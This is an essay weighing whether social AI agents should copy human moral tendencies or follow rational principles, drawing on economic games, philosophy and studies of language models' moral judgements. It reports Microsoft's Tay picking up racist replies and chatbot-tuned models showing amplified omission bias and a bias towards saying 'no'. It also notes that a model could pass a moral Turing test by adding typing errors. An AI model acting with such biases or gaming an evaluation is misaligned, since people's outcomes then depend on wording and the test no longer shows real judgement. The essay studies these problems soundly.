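# Whether social AI agents should imitate human moral behaviour or follow normative rationality

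## The question and the terms it needs

A social agent is an artificial system whose results depend on what people or other agents do in response to it. Examples include a program that haggles over prices, a self-driving car taking its turn at a four-way stop, and a care robot deciding how often to remind an elderly man about his pills. The builders of such a system have to choose a standard of conduct for it. Researchers in economics, philosophy and machine ethics (the study of moral standards for artificial systems) disagree about where that standard should come from. Some would base it on how people actually treat one another, while others would base it on principles of rational choice, or of rational morality, that would hold even if nobody followed them.

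Suppose an agent must divide ten dollars between its owner and a stranger who has no say. It could give the stranger what people typically give in such experiments, a little under three dollars. It could keep everything for its owner, since the stranger can't retaliate. Or it could apply a rule of fair division and, if neither party has a special claim, split the money evenly. The agent would have the same options if it were handing out ten tedious chores. An engineer could easily program any of these policies, but it is harder to justify choosing one. "People do it" and "it is rational" are both less clear as reasons than they look.

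### Describing conduct and setting a standard for it

The word "morality" has two senses. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality*, the descriptive sense covers codes of conduct that a society, a group or an individual in fact accepts or puts forward. The normative sense is a code that all rational people would put forward under specified conditions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Morality* makes nearly the same distinction, between what people judge to be good or bad and what actually is good or bad. Its second sense doesn't mention rational people, which matters a little here because someone could believe in moral truths and still doubt that rationality alone leads to them.

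Moral tendencies are regularities in how people in fact share, reciprocate, punish and judge, and they are purely descriptive. Some societies put loyalty to the group above preventing harm, and their members may see nothing wrong in an act that badly hurts innocent outsiders if it shows loyalty. An anthropologist can report this accurately without thinking that anyone should behave that way. An engineer who fits a model to such a society's choices is in the same position until the system is deployed. Once the system acts on the model, the description becomes a standard for its behaviour, and using it that way needs to be justified.

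The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a comparison with food, distinguishing what people regard as food from what they would regard as food if they were rational and fully informed. People eat plenty that they can't digest and pass up plenty that would nourish them, so even a perfect list of what they regard as food would not match the second list.

Ethical relativists such as Gilbert Harman and Jesse Prinz deny that there is any morality beyond those of actual societies and individuals. If they are right, a designer has no universal code to implement and can only ask whose morality to copy. Other writers try to derive a standard from the function of existing moralities. The psychologist Joshua Greene, for example, defines morality as a set of psychological adaptations that allow otherwise selfish individuals to benefit from cooperation. But some moralities are dysfunctional and don't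 provide this benefit, so a definition like Greene's may describe a theorist's view of morality's purpose more accurately than it describes what existing moralities do.

Theories of choice can also be used either to describe how people choose or to prescribe how they should. Normative rationality concerns how an agent ought to choose. Economists have often used expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, to describe and predict behaviour, but it fails at that in many real situations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, these failures do not settle whether people should choose as the theory prescribes. So human departures from the theory do not by themselves justify building artificial agents that depart from it too. A proof that a rational agent would keep all ten dollars is also not evidence of what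 people will do.

### Three senses of "rational"

Expected utility theory ranks acts by a weighted average. For each possible outcome $o$ of an act $A$, the agent takes the probability of $o$ given $A$, multiplies it by the utility of $o$, and adds up the results:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

The agent then picks the act with the highest total. The formula doesn't specify what $U$ measures. For Bentham and Mill it was pleasure or happiness. Most decision theorists today treat it as a measure of the agent's preferences, while John Broome takes it to measure how objectively good outcomes are. Preferences don't have to be selfish. Someone who would rather give money to charity than spend it on lavish dinners, or would rather die than let his child die, can act on that preference and still maximize expected utility. Amartya Sen proposed in 1977 that representing a person's psychology takes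 three rankings: one for narrow self-interest, one for self-interest widened by sympathy, and one for commitments that may require the person to act against both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* therefore treats the orthodox theory as a minimal account of rationality, which covers how attitudes fit together but not which values are appropriate.

The description "a rational agent" is incomplete until someone specifies whose interests count, and how. Self-interested rationality means maximizing one's own expected payoff, and economists call an agent that does this *homo economicus*. Impartial rationality means maximizing expected welfare with everyone's interests counted equally, which is the utilitarian standard. Principled rationality, as in Kantian ethics, means acting only on reasons that one could consistently accept everyone acting on. Unlike the other two,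 it tests the reason behind an act and need not rank outcomes.

With the ten dollars, the self-interested agent keeps everything, counting its owner's payoff as its own. What the impartial agent does depends on how much good the money does each person. If every dollar added the same welfare to either person, all divisions would have the same total and the agent would have no reason to prefer any of them. But an extra dollar usually matters less to someone who already has many, as Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738. Suppose, for illustration, that welfare equals the square root of the dollars received. An even split then yields about 2.24 for each person, or 4.47 in all, while keeping everything yields 3.16, so the impartial agent splits the money evenly if the two people start out equally well off. If the stranger is much poorer, it gives away more than half, perhaps all of it. The principled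 agent can keep everything on the grounds that it happens to be holding the money only if that reason would be acceptable from anyone holding it, including when the agent's owner is the stranger. Philosophers can argue about whether the reason is strictly inconsistent or merely unwelcome, but an even split between people with equal claims raises no such difficulty.

The impartial sense also requires an agent to compare utility between people so that it can add up everyone's welfare, which the self-interested sense does not. If utility only measures each person's preferences, there is no obvious way to compare a utility of 10 for Alice with a utility of 10 for Bob.

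AI textbooks make a distinction that resembles this dispute. They sort definitions of the field partly by whether success means matching human performance or approaching an ideal. "Acting humanly" is the aim behind the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, which a machine passes if a questioner can't tell its answers from a person's. "Acting rationally" means doing the right thing given what the system knows. The distinction is about intelligence rather than morality, and the "right thing" is whatever best serves the objective the system already has. In the talk *Why and How Should Robots Behave Ethically?*, the roboticist Kuipers starts from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, which defines rationality as choosing actions to maximize expected utility, and says the key issue is how designers define utility. Utility could in principle reflect everyone's welfare, but Kuipers grants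 that this is often hard to implement, and designers often fall back on the agent's own reward. He thinks using the agent's own reward suits entertainment and war games but works badly in society.

### The games

Economists study these matters with small games, usually for real money, in which self-interest and other motives point to different moves.

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum with another, who receives whatever the first player gives. In the ultimatum game, the first player, the proposer, makes an offer that the second, the responder, can refuse, and then both get nothing. A self-interested responder accepts any positive amount, so a self-interested proposer who expects this offers the smallest amount possible. Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, describe what people do instead. Christoph Engel published the one on the dictator game in 2011.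 The one on the ultimatum game, *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen, 2004), combined 75 results from 37 papers.

| | Self-interested players | People, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game: share given | nothing | 28.3% (64% of dictators give something) |
| Ultimatum game: share offered | the smallest possible | 40% |
| Ultimatum game: offers refused | no positive offer | 16% |

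The average ultimatum offer of 40% could reflect generosity, prudence or both. People refuse low offers more often than high ones, so a proposer who knows this and cares only about money will offer well above the minimum. Dictators, who have no refusal to fear, give less. The gap between 40% and 28% is only a rough measure of prudence, since the two averages come from different experiments. Oosterbeek and colleagues also found that responders behaved differently across geographical regions while proposers did not, so an agent that copies human responders has to copy those of a particular region.

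Dictator giving also depends on the options available. FORRT's *Dictator games*, a record in an atlas of replications, includes a 2014 reanalysis by Zhang and Ortmann that confirmed Engel's results with one important exception. Giving drops by an economically significant amount when dictators can take money from the other player as well as give it, an effect that Engel had not detected. The 28% figure therefore describes people who face one particular set of choices, and it would be a mistake to read it as the human rate of generosity.

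The trust game adds the risk that the other player won't share the gains. In Kuipers's version, Alice has ten dollars and Bob has five. She can keep her money or invest it with Bob, who turns the combined fifteen into forty and then either splits it evenly or keeps it all. A self-interested Bob would keep it all, so a self-interested Alice doesn't invest, and they stay at ten and five when they could have had twenty each. In the usual laboratory version, the first player chooses how much to send, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player chooses how much to return. In *Trust games*, Johnson and Mislin (2011) gathered 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. The amount people sent depended partly on whether their counterpart was simulated, which is a reason for caution in applying results about people to machines.

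In a public goods game, several players decide how much money to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by two or three and divides it equally among all the players, regardless of who contributed. With four players and a doubled pool, a player gets back only fifty cents of each dollar they put in, so a self-interested player contributes nothing, even though all four would double their money if everyone contributed everything.

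The prisoner's dilemma reduces the conflict to two players, who each cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

A self-interested player scores more by defecting whatever the other does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so two such players end up with 1 point each. An impartial agent counts both players' points equally. If the other player cooperates, the total is 6 points when the agent cooperates and 5 when it defects. If the other defects, the totals are 5 and 2. The impartial agent therefore cooperates either way. A principled agent that asks what would happen if everyone acted as it does also cooperates, because each player would get 3 points if everyone cooperated and 1 if everyone defected. The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen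 Weibull have given part of this last motive to a model agent they call *homo moralis*. The claim that rational agents defect is therefore true of the self-interested agent but not of the other two.

In formal game theory, the numbers in a game should already include everything a player cares about, so a game theorist will fairly object that an agent who cares about the total is no longer playing a prisoner's dilemma. The objection is harmless if the points are material payoffs, like dollars or years in prison, and the agent's utility is a separate question. Kuipers observes that in games like this, real people typically do better than the outcome game theory predicts for selfish players.

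### The human tendencies in dispute

People in these games do some things that many would like a machine to copy. They show fairness when they share with someone who can't punish them for keeping everything. They show reciprocity when they match the conduct of others. Many participants in public goods experiments are what Chaudhuri (2011) calls conditional cooperators, who contribute more when they believe that the rest of the group is contributing more. People also engage in costly punishment, paying to reduce a free rider's earnings. According to Chaudhuri's survey, conditional cooperators can often keep contributions high by punishing in this way. Balliet and Van Lange reviewed 83 studies with 7,361 participants in 18 societies, and found that punishment promotes cooperation more strongly where trust is high. An agent that copied the habit of punishing might therefore not get the same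 benefit everywhere.

People have other tendencies that few would defend if asked. They favour members of their own group, and experimenters look for this bias even in groups they have created solely from a shared taste in paintings. People also give more when others can see them. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues found in the 1990s that giving in the dictator game fell by about half under double-blind procedures, in which not even the experimenter can tell who gave what. People also tend to judge a harmful omission more leniently than a harmful act with the same result, so a man who silently lets a colleague drink from a contaminated glass gets less blame than one who hands it to him.

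Sorting these tendencies into admired and suspect already relies on a standard, and the three senses of rationality sort them differently. For *homo economicus*, giving more when watched is sensible because a good reputation is useful, while sharing with an anonymous stranger is odd. An impartial agent would object to in-group favour, but it would also be uneasy about refusing an ultimatum offer, because refusal leaves both players with nothing, unless it teaches someone to make better offers later. Many Kantians would defend some version of the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. So even the claim that a human tendency is an error needs an argument from outside the data.

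The imitation view is that social agents should reproduce human moral tendencies. The rational-principle view is that they should follow norms whose justification does not depend on how people are observed to behave. The corrected-human view is that agents should start from human morality and remove or override its errors.

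## The case for imitating human moral behaviour

Defenders of the imitation view want social AI agents to behave roughly as people do because they think every other standard is either unavailable or harder to live with. They can hold this view while accepting that people are often selfish and inconsistent.

### Morality as a human product

One argument for imitation is that if there is no moral standard outside human ways of living, a machine has nothing else to follow. The philosopher Regina Rini describes the view behind this argument in *Raising good robots*, a 2017 essay for the magazine Aeon, although she rejects the conclusion. On this view, which she calls Organic, morals are idealised aspects of human nature, and living morally means living the right sort of life for the kind of creature a human happens to be. She finds it in Aristotle, David Hume, Charles Darwin and Bernard Williams.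 On the opposing Celestial view, morality is objective and applies to anything that can make choices. Kant held that the rule against lying binds every rational being, human or not, and the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick wanted actions justified from "the point of view of the universe".

In Rini's example, a driverless car is taking your two children to school when three unfamiliar children appear on a slippery road. The car can avoid killing them only by swerving into a flooded ditch, where your two will almost certainly drown. An impartially rational agent would swerve. A Celestial utilitarian would say that your horror at this comes from an attachment that evolution happened to give you and that has no moral weight. On the Organic view, caring more about your own children can be part of how humans ought to live, and a car that ignores this may be making a moral mistake.

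A defender of imitation starts from the Organic view and adds that a social agent lives among people and has no moral tradition of its own. Human morality is then the only standard available, so designers should train the agent to think as people do. Under this approach, Rini writes, the agent would constantly simulate a human perspective, and its makers would go slowly and never let it teach itself morality.

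Organic philosophers would themselves object to part of this, because they treat human nature as a starting point that reflection will change. Rini notes that much of our cultural heritage values men above women without any plausible justification, and that people who want to live consistently will try to get rid of such things. So even apart from the naturalistic fallacy (inferring that something ought to be done because people do it), the Organic view supports copying only the moral tendencies that survive reflection. An experimenter's record also includes many that would not.

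Rini's own objection is that machines aren't human. They won't be born, age or have ancestors, and if morality depends on a creature's nature, theirs ought to differ from ours. She imagines a "First Robot Existentialist" that realises this and asks why its makers gave it human morals. The truthful answer would be that doing so was useful and safe for humans, and oppressed groups have learned to distrust that kind of answer. She would rather raise machines as parents raise teenagers. They would begin with human norms and could later depart from them if they gave reasons people could understand. People would step in only to prevent obvious and immediate harm.

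The AI researcher Joanna Bryson (2015) had criticised the comparison with children two years earlier. She thinks making a robot is more like writing a novel, because its builders can decide how many limbs it has, what it senses and what it wants, while parents shape a child only a little. If she is right, a robot has no prior nature for human morals to distort, and Rini's existentialist has less reason to object. But defenders of imitation can't then appeal to nature either, because the designer chooses the robot's nature. Bryson's description also fits hand-written programs better than systems that learn from data, whose developers often get behaviour they didn't intend.

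Rini makes a practical point that supports the imitation view more than the Organic premise does. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that some experts took for a mistake, but it won the game, so people could tell that it was playing well. Ethics has no comparable test. If machines began protecting sofas as carefully as babies, we couldn't tell whether they had discovered a moral truth or were broken, and we would almost certainly switch them off. So even someone who fully believes in objective morality has a reason to keep machines close to human norms. That reason is much weaker for small departures, such as no longer favouring one's own group, because people can follow the argument for the change and check whether a machine has made it.

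### No theory ready to program

Even if moral truth exists, no one has written it down in a form that a machine can apply. The first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. Rini asks what a robot surgeon should do under that law with a pianist who has gangrene in her dominant hand. She will die without an amputation and swears she would rather die than live without playing, but she is feverish and may not mean it. Both operating and waiting would harm her. The law can't settle the case until someone decides what "harm" means, which medical ethicists still debate.

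The theories also disagree with one another. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer 657 moral dilemmas in the role of a utilitarian, a Kantian, a virtue ethicist, a care ethicist (who puts obligations within relationships first) and a contractualist (who asks which act nobody could reasonably reject). In 218 dilemmas, at least one role consistently favoured one outcome while another consistently favoured the opposite. Utilitarian and Kantian answers clashed in 166 of these. All five roles gave identical answers in 256 dilemmas. The dilemmas came from a set designed to be ambiguous, and a language model in the role of a Kantian may not reason as a good Kantian would, so these figures are weak evidence of how often the theories conflict on moral questions in general.

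Defenders of imitation conclude that designers should skip moral theory and have agents learn from people, who handle moral problems daily without a theory. This is a good argument against waiting for a complete moral theory, but it doesn't rule out using a partial one, such as a ban on deceiving users for profit. People also disagree about morality. Averaging their answers hides the disagreement without resolving it, and someone still has to choose whose answers to collect.

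### Norms that people can predict

The third argument is about cooperation and does not depend on the other two. Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, has worked with the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz on the moral competence of social robots. In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), Malle says that norms guide people's choices, make behaviour predictable and settle who does what. He speculates that people know more norms than words. They also know when one norm overrides another, and that punching someone is acceptable in a prize fight but not at a business meeting.

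Malle argues that human behaviour is too varied for a programmer to anticipate every case, yet people find one another reasonably predictable because they infer what others believe and want, and know the norms that constrain them. A robot with both abilities could predict people much better. He thinks people might let a robot look after a toddler or an elderly parent only once it had these abilities.

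Malle's argument shows that a robot needs to know human norms, but an agent can know norms without following them, as a con artist does. The case for imitation therefore also needs the premise that people will rely on an agent only if it follows those norms. This is plausible, because a person who expects an even split can plan around an agent that splits evenly, and can complain in familiar terms when it doesn't. Shared norms also make correction easier. In 2012 Scheutz and colleagues described a way to update a robot's planner as it runs, using instructions in ordinary language. Telling a robot "don't interrupt her when she's on the phone" works much better if it already has some idea of what an interruption is.

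The norms don't settle some of the cases that matter most. Malle opens with a cancer patient who begs a robot nurse for more morphine when the supervising doctor can't be reached, and a drunk car owner who urgently needs to get her child to hospital. People who share all the relevant norms could still disagree about both cases.

Malle wants robots to adopt the norms that people hold one another to, but to leave out much of how people actually behave. He expects a well-built robot to be free of selfishness, anger and envy. Such a robot would also be more consistent than people, who often break the norms they teach.

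### How engineers copy morality

In the simplest form of imitation, an engineer collects $n$ situations $s_i$ together with what a person did in each, $a_i$. The engineer then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of a model until it gives those actions the highest possible probability:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{\theta}(a_i \mid s_i)$$

The formula has no term for right and wrong. If most people in the data walk past a beggar, the best-fitting model assigns a high probability to walking past.

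Howard and Muntean, in *Artificial Moral Cognition* (2017), propose an agent of this kind. They argue that designers shouldn't build moral agents on rule-following. Their agent takes data about how people behaved and sorts the behaviour by its moral patterns. It combines neural networks with evolutionary computation, in which a program generates many candidate solutions, keeps the better ones, varies them and repeats. They take their example from Garrett Hardin's lifeboat, which has limited room while people in the water ask to come aboard. They present the result as a form of virtue ethics for machines, since the agent acquires dispositions through experience much as a person acquires a character. They also connect it with moral particularism, the view that moral judgement doesn't depend on general principles. But a record of what people did in lifeboats contains cowardice as well as virtue,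 and the agent can't recognise the good examples by their frequency alone.

Malle suggests that robots learn more like children do. A child notices regularities in behaviour and, when someone breaks one, judges from the severity of the reaction whether it is a strict rule or only a convenience. Since few robots will have years of home life, he proposes showing them films and television, with people helping to categorise the behaviour shown. People would also teach them the norms they can't learn by watching, such as a ban on something that nobody in the footage does.

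The Moral Machine was an online survey in which participants chose between two outcomes of an imaginary, unavoidable driverless-car crash, such as killing two elderly pedestrians or one young passenger. In 2018 Edmond Awad and colleagues reported about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. They estimated how much each feature of the potential victims affected people's choices, and found strong preferences for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. These results are a statistical description of people's preferences, and programming a car to follow them would require a further argument.

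In 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues introduced Delphi, a language model trained on about 1.7 million examples of people's judgements of everyday situations. When a user types in an act, Delphi returns a short assessment, such as that helping a friend is good but helping a friend spread fake news is bad.

"Imitating human morality" can mean copying what people do, what they say they would do, or what they approve of in others. These often differ. A man may sincerely condemn people who ignore a stranger in trouble, yet hurry past one on his way to work. An agent that copied his moral judgements would behave better than one that copied his conduct, but it would be easier to tell apart from him.

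Large language models learn first from text, which mixes accounts of how people behave with fiction, advice and argument. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, point out that such models tend to replicate the most common usage patterns in their training data. But how often people write about an action is a poor guide to how often they do it, and an even poorer guide to whether they should.

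Designers also have to decide whose morality to copy. Malle's answer is that a robot should learn the norms of the community it serves, as a newborn does. This works for a robot in one care home but is less helpful for a chatbot with users all over the world. PsyPost reports that most of the text such systems learn from comes from Western, educated societies. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) put Moral Machine dilemmas to language models in several languages and found that the models' preferences differed from people's, sometimes very strongly. It also found that a single model's preferences varied with the language of the question, so a model can lack a consistent morality.

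### The moral Turing test

If the aim is to match people, a natural measure of success is whether anyone can tell the machine from a person. In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser discussed a version of Turing's test confined to morality, which a machine passes if the interrogator can't identify it more often than chance. The test is attractive because people who disagree about moral theory can still run it.

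The moral Turing test also rewards human faults. A judge could identify a machine that never lied or favoured its friends because it behaved too well, so its designers could improve its score by adding a little dishonesty. Allen and colleagues recognised this problem and considered a comparative version, in which the judge decides whether the human or the machine behaved less morally, and the machine passes if it isn't chosen too often. This removes the incentive to add faults, but it requires the judge to have a standard of better and worse conduct, which the original test was meant to avoid.

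In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) ran a version of the test with written answers. They put 60 scenarios to 30 people and to two old language models from the GPT-3.5 family. Another 153 people read the answers and guessed whether each came from a person or a model, with a bonus of 5 cents per correct guess. Both models failed, because readers identified the source correctly 64% of the time with the earlier model and 71% with the later, more advanced one, where guessing would give 50%.

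In the harrowing cases, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, readers agreed with the models' answers more than with the human ones. But they agreed less with answers they believed came from a machine, whatever the true source. Length, typing errors and first-person pronouns affected their guesses about the source but weren't themselves associated with agreement. A developer could therefore bring a model closer to passing the test by adding typing errors, without changing its moral judgement. That seems to me a decisive reason against using the test as the measure of a good moral agent, even if one accepts imitation as the goal.

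### Errors copied and enlarged

A model that copied people perfectly would make their mistakes at the same rate, but in practice a real model can make them more often. Suppose that 60% of people in some dilemma do nothing. A model that fits the data gives inaction a probability of 60%, but if its operators have it always choose the most likely action, it will do nothing every time.

People in Garcia and colleagues' study endorsed sacrificing one person to save several more readily when the act was impersonal, like pressing a button, than when they had to use their own hands. The gap was 0.69 standard deviations for people, 2.23 for the earlier model and 12.11 for the later one, whose figure was so high partly because its answers varied so little. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, likewise found that models broadly shared people's preferences for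 saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but tended to make more uncompromising choices. Such comparisons are fragile, however. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change the answers, and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements don't stand.

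In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) included rewording in their study design. They compared people with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct, then looked for the source of the differences.

| Study | People | Material | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 285 | 13 moral dilemmas and 9 collective action problems | Models favoured inaction more than people did in the dilemmas, and were more altruistic in the collective problems |
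| 2 | 474 | Dilemmas in logically equivalent wordings | The leaning towards inaction recurred, and most models also leaned towards "no" |
| 3 | 491 | Everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit | Both biases recurred in the models |
| 4 | none reported | Three versions of Llama 3.1 | Only the chatbot version showed strong biases |

The models' bias towards inaction is a stronger form of the omission bias that people have, but people's answers didn't show the models' bias towards "no". 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example in which you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. A model that answers "no" to both "Do you leave the call to help?" and "Do you stay on the call rather than help?" stays in the first case and leaves in the second, so whether the roommate gets help depends on how the question is worded.

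The altruism in the first study is also a failure of imitation, though few would complain about it.

More recent models still show something similar. Lee and colleagues wrote two versions of each of their 218 contested dilemmas. In one version of an example, a friend will put down a badly injured deer only if you tell them to. In the other, the friend will do it unless you stop them. A model that answers "no" to intervening both times leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets it die in the second, which Lee and colleagues count as omission bias. The rate ranged from 6% to 55% across 13 models, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 18% and Grok 4.3 at 12%. Larger models had lower rates than smaller ones in the same family, with 11% against 49% for Llama 3.1 and 17% against 27% for Qwen3.5.

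The dilemmas behind these figures tend to bring the bias out. On a random sample of the full pool, the average for the eight models in the main test fell from 30% to 17%. Lee and colleagues tested no people, so their results can't show whether the newer models exaggerate a human bias or merely share it. In their design, inaction also always corresponds to "no", so a model that leans towards the word "no" gets the same score as one that leans towards doing nothing. Cheung and colleagues' second study separated these two tendencies.

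The fourth study gives defenders of imitation a good reply. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), the strong biases appeared in the version of Llama that its developers had tuned to be a good chatbot. They didn't appear in the version that had only learned from text, or in Centaur, a version that researchers had tuned on people's recorded responses in psychology experiments. Maier told Dolan that collecting people's ratings of a model's answers, a common way to tune chatbots, isn't enough to detect or prevent these problems. Defenders can argue that copying people's choices worked, and that the trouble began when developers trained the model to please people.

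The reply is based on one family of models, and other evidence complicates it. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, swapped the tuning data between models and found that models with the same initial training had more similar cognitive biases than models with the same tuning data. They studied cognitive biases in general, so moral omission bias could still be an exception. Accepting the reply also means rejecting one kind of imitation to defend another, since ratings of answers are human judgements too. An engineer who accepts it should prefer records of what people choose to records of what they approve of. Even then, an agent that matched people exactly would have as much omission bias as they do.

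## The case for rational principles

Calling omission bias an error assumes a standard that does not come from the data. Defenders of the rational-principle view want designers to state that standard openly, justify it and build it into the agent. They disagree about what "rational" should mean, so the view has principled, impartial and self-interested versions.

### From "is" to "ought"

The case for rational principles starts with an argument against imitation. In *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) divide value alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act on acceptable values, into two kinds. Mimetic alignment copies human activity that bears on values, including people's choices, survey answers and writing. Anchored alignment ties a machine's behaviour to values worth having for their own sake, such as honesty, fairness or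 health. A mimetic machine would be as honest as the average person, while an anchored one would always be honest, apart from the exceptions that moral philosophers usually allow, such as lying to a gunman who asks where your spouse is. They call an anchored system that also has a mimetic part hybrid.

Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Mimetic alignment takes its standard from facts about what people do, prefer or say.
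2. A conclusion about what ought to be done needs at least one premise about what ought to be done.
3. So facts about people cannot, by themselves, justify the claim that a machine ought to behave in a certain way.
4. One could fill the gap with the premise that machines ought to have the values we observe in people, but that premise is unacceptable.
5. So designers should anchor machines in principles that they can justify independently.

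To ignore the second step is to commit what Kim and colleagues call the naturalistic fallacy. G. E. Moore coined the name in 1903 for a slightly different mistake, that of defining "good" as some natural property such as pleasure. From "few people tell the truth", nobody can validly conclude that lying is ethical. Lying might still be ethical, but the premise gives no reason to think so. Kim and colleagues put the rule in symbols:

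$$\forall c\,\forall p\,\big((Nc \wedge Gc) \rightarrow Np\big)$$

Here $c$ is the conclusion and $p$ is the full set of premises. $N$ means "is normative", and a set of premises counts as normative if at least one of them is. $Gc$ means that the premises alone ground the conclusion. So if the premises alone ground a normative conclusion, at least one of them must be normative too.

They give two reasons for the fourth step. Research suggests that most people cheat a little, so a machine that copied them would cheat too. People also see some values in others that they don't want even for themselves. Their cautionary example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned conversation from Twitter users. Some users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it began replying in kind, and Microsoft shut it down.

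Removing objectionable preferences from a record of human opinion can create other problems. The Moral Machine survey left out race, so a car built on its results wouldn't discriminate by race. But Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, point out that leaving race out was itself an ethical choice. It made the survey a less accurate description of people's values, and the designers still hadn't checked the remaining preferences, such as the one for the young over the old, against any moral standard. Adding up votes doesn't solve the problem either, since majorities can choose injustice, as when Pennsylvania's constitutional convention voted 77 to 45 in 1838 to deny black men the vote.

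### What the argument defeats

The first three steps refute only the claim that robots should do something simply because people do it. But most defenders of imitation have a normative premise. One could argue from Malle's work that people ought to be able to rely on the robots around them, that they can rely only on robots that follow familiar norms, and that robots therefore ought to follow familiar norms. That argument contains no fallacy, so a critic has to dispute one of its premises. The same is true of Rini's point that people couldn't tell a machine's moral discovery from a malfunction.

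The argument therefore depends a lot on its fourth step, where Kim and colleagues reject the very crude premise that machines should copy everything people do. Someone who favours imitation could instead want machines to follow the norms that people hold one another to, or the norms that people would keep after reflection. The evidence about cheating is no objection to either proposal, because people who cheat a little generally still condemn cheats.

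Kim and colleagues argue that if trainers keep bad examples away from a machine, its norms really come from the trainers' principles, which the trainers should state and defend. Their example is a robotic wheelchair, built by Johnson and Kuipers, that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. It learned this because the pedestrians were well behaved, and on a crowded New York street it might have learned to jostle. By Kim and colleagues' definitions, the wheelchair is hybrid, and so is almost any imitation whose designer has thought about what to copy. This makes their conclusion easy to accept but weaker than it first appears, because the principle designers need could still be to have the machine imitate people most of the time.

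### Three principles and the facts they need

Kim and colleagues draw on deontological ethics, which judges an act by the reasons and rules behind it and not only by its results. They try to derive three principles from the single idea that whether something is a good reason does not depend on who has it.

The generalization principle comes first. Suppose you see watches on open display in a shop and steal one. Your reasons are that you want a new watch and that you can get away with taking it. Let $C_1(a)$ mean that agent $a$ wants an item on display, $C_2(a)$ that $a$ can get away with stealing it, and $A(a)$ that $a$ steals it. Your action plan is then

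$$\big(C_1(a) \wedge C_2(a)\big) \Rightarrow_a A(a)$$

where the arrow means that $a$ takes the reasons on the left to justify the act on the right. If $C(a)$ stands for all of an agent's reasons together, a plan passes the test only if

$$\Diamond_a P\Big(\forall x\big(C(x) \Rightarrow_x A(x)\big) \wedge C(a) \wedge A(a)\Big)$$

$P$ means "it is physically possible that", and $\Diamond_a$ means "$a$ can rationally believe that". You must be able to believe that everyone could adopt your plan while your own reasons still held and you acted on them. For example, if everyone stole watches whenever they wanted one and could get away with it, shops would add security. You could then no longer get away with it, so one of your reasons would be false and the plan fails this requirement.

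Observation is needed only at the end. Ethics supplies the condition that the plan must meet. Whether the plan meets it depends on how shopkeepers would react to widespread theft, and a researcher could ask them. The designer of a self-driving ambulance could use the same method to test a plan to sound the siren whenever that would save time, even on trips that aren't emergencies. If surveys show that drivers would ignore sirens once every ambulance did this, the plan fails.

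People's moral opinions can be among the facts. Pushing in from a side road is dangerous where drivers usually wait for a gap, but harmless where drivers on the main road expect it and make room, so the anchored car needs to know the local custom. It would then drive much as an imitating car does. But if local drivers also had a habit of forcing cyclists off the road, the imitating car would pick it up and the anchored car would not.

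The second principle, respect for autonomy, forbids an agent to adopt a plan that it must rationally believe to be inconsistent with someone else's ethical plan, unless that person has given informed consent. Suppose $a$ plans to do $A_a$ for reasons $C_a$, while $b$ plans to do $A_b$ for reasons $C_b$. The two plans are consistent if

$$\Diamond_a P(A_a \wedge A_b) \;\vee\; \neg\Box_a P(C_a \wedge C_b)$$

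Either $a$ can rationally believe that both acts could happen, or $a$ can rationally believe that the two sets of reasons could never apply together. The second alternative allows some uses of force. Suppose a man plans to cross the road provided no car is coming. If you drag him back from a car he hasn't noticed, you haven't interfered with his plan, because it didn't cover crossing in front of a car.

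The third principle is utility maximization, which applies only to acts that pass the first two tests. Let $u(A)$ be the total expected utility, for everyone affected, of doing $A$ in the agent's circumstances, and let $\mathcal{E}$ be the set of available acts that pass those two tests. The agent must be able to believe rationally that nothing in the set does better than $A$:

$$\Diamond_a\Big(u(A) \ge \max_{B \in \mathcal{E}} u(B)\Big)$$

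This order settles many conflicts between the principles because it rules out any act that violates autonomy, however much utility the act would produce. The drawback is that it can leave utility out of a decision entirely, as one of Kim and colleagues' own cases shows. A pedestrian runs in front of a car while another car follows closely behind. Failing to brake is certain to kill or seriously injure the pedestrian. Braking might or might not cause a crash, so the driver can believe it is compatible with everyone's plans. Only braking passes the autonomy test, so the driver should brake without even considering utility.

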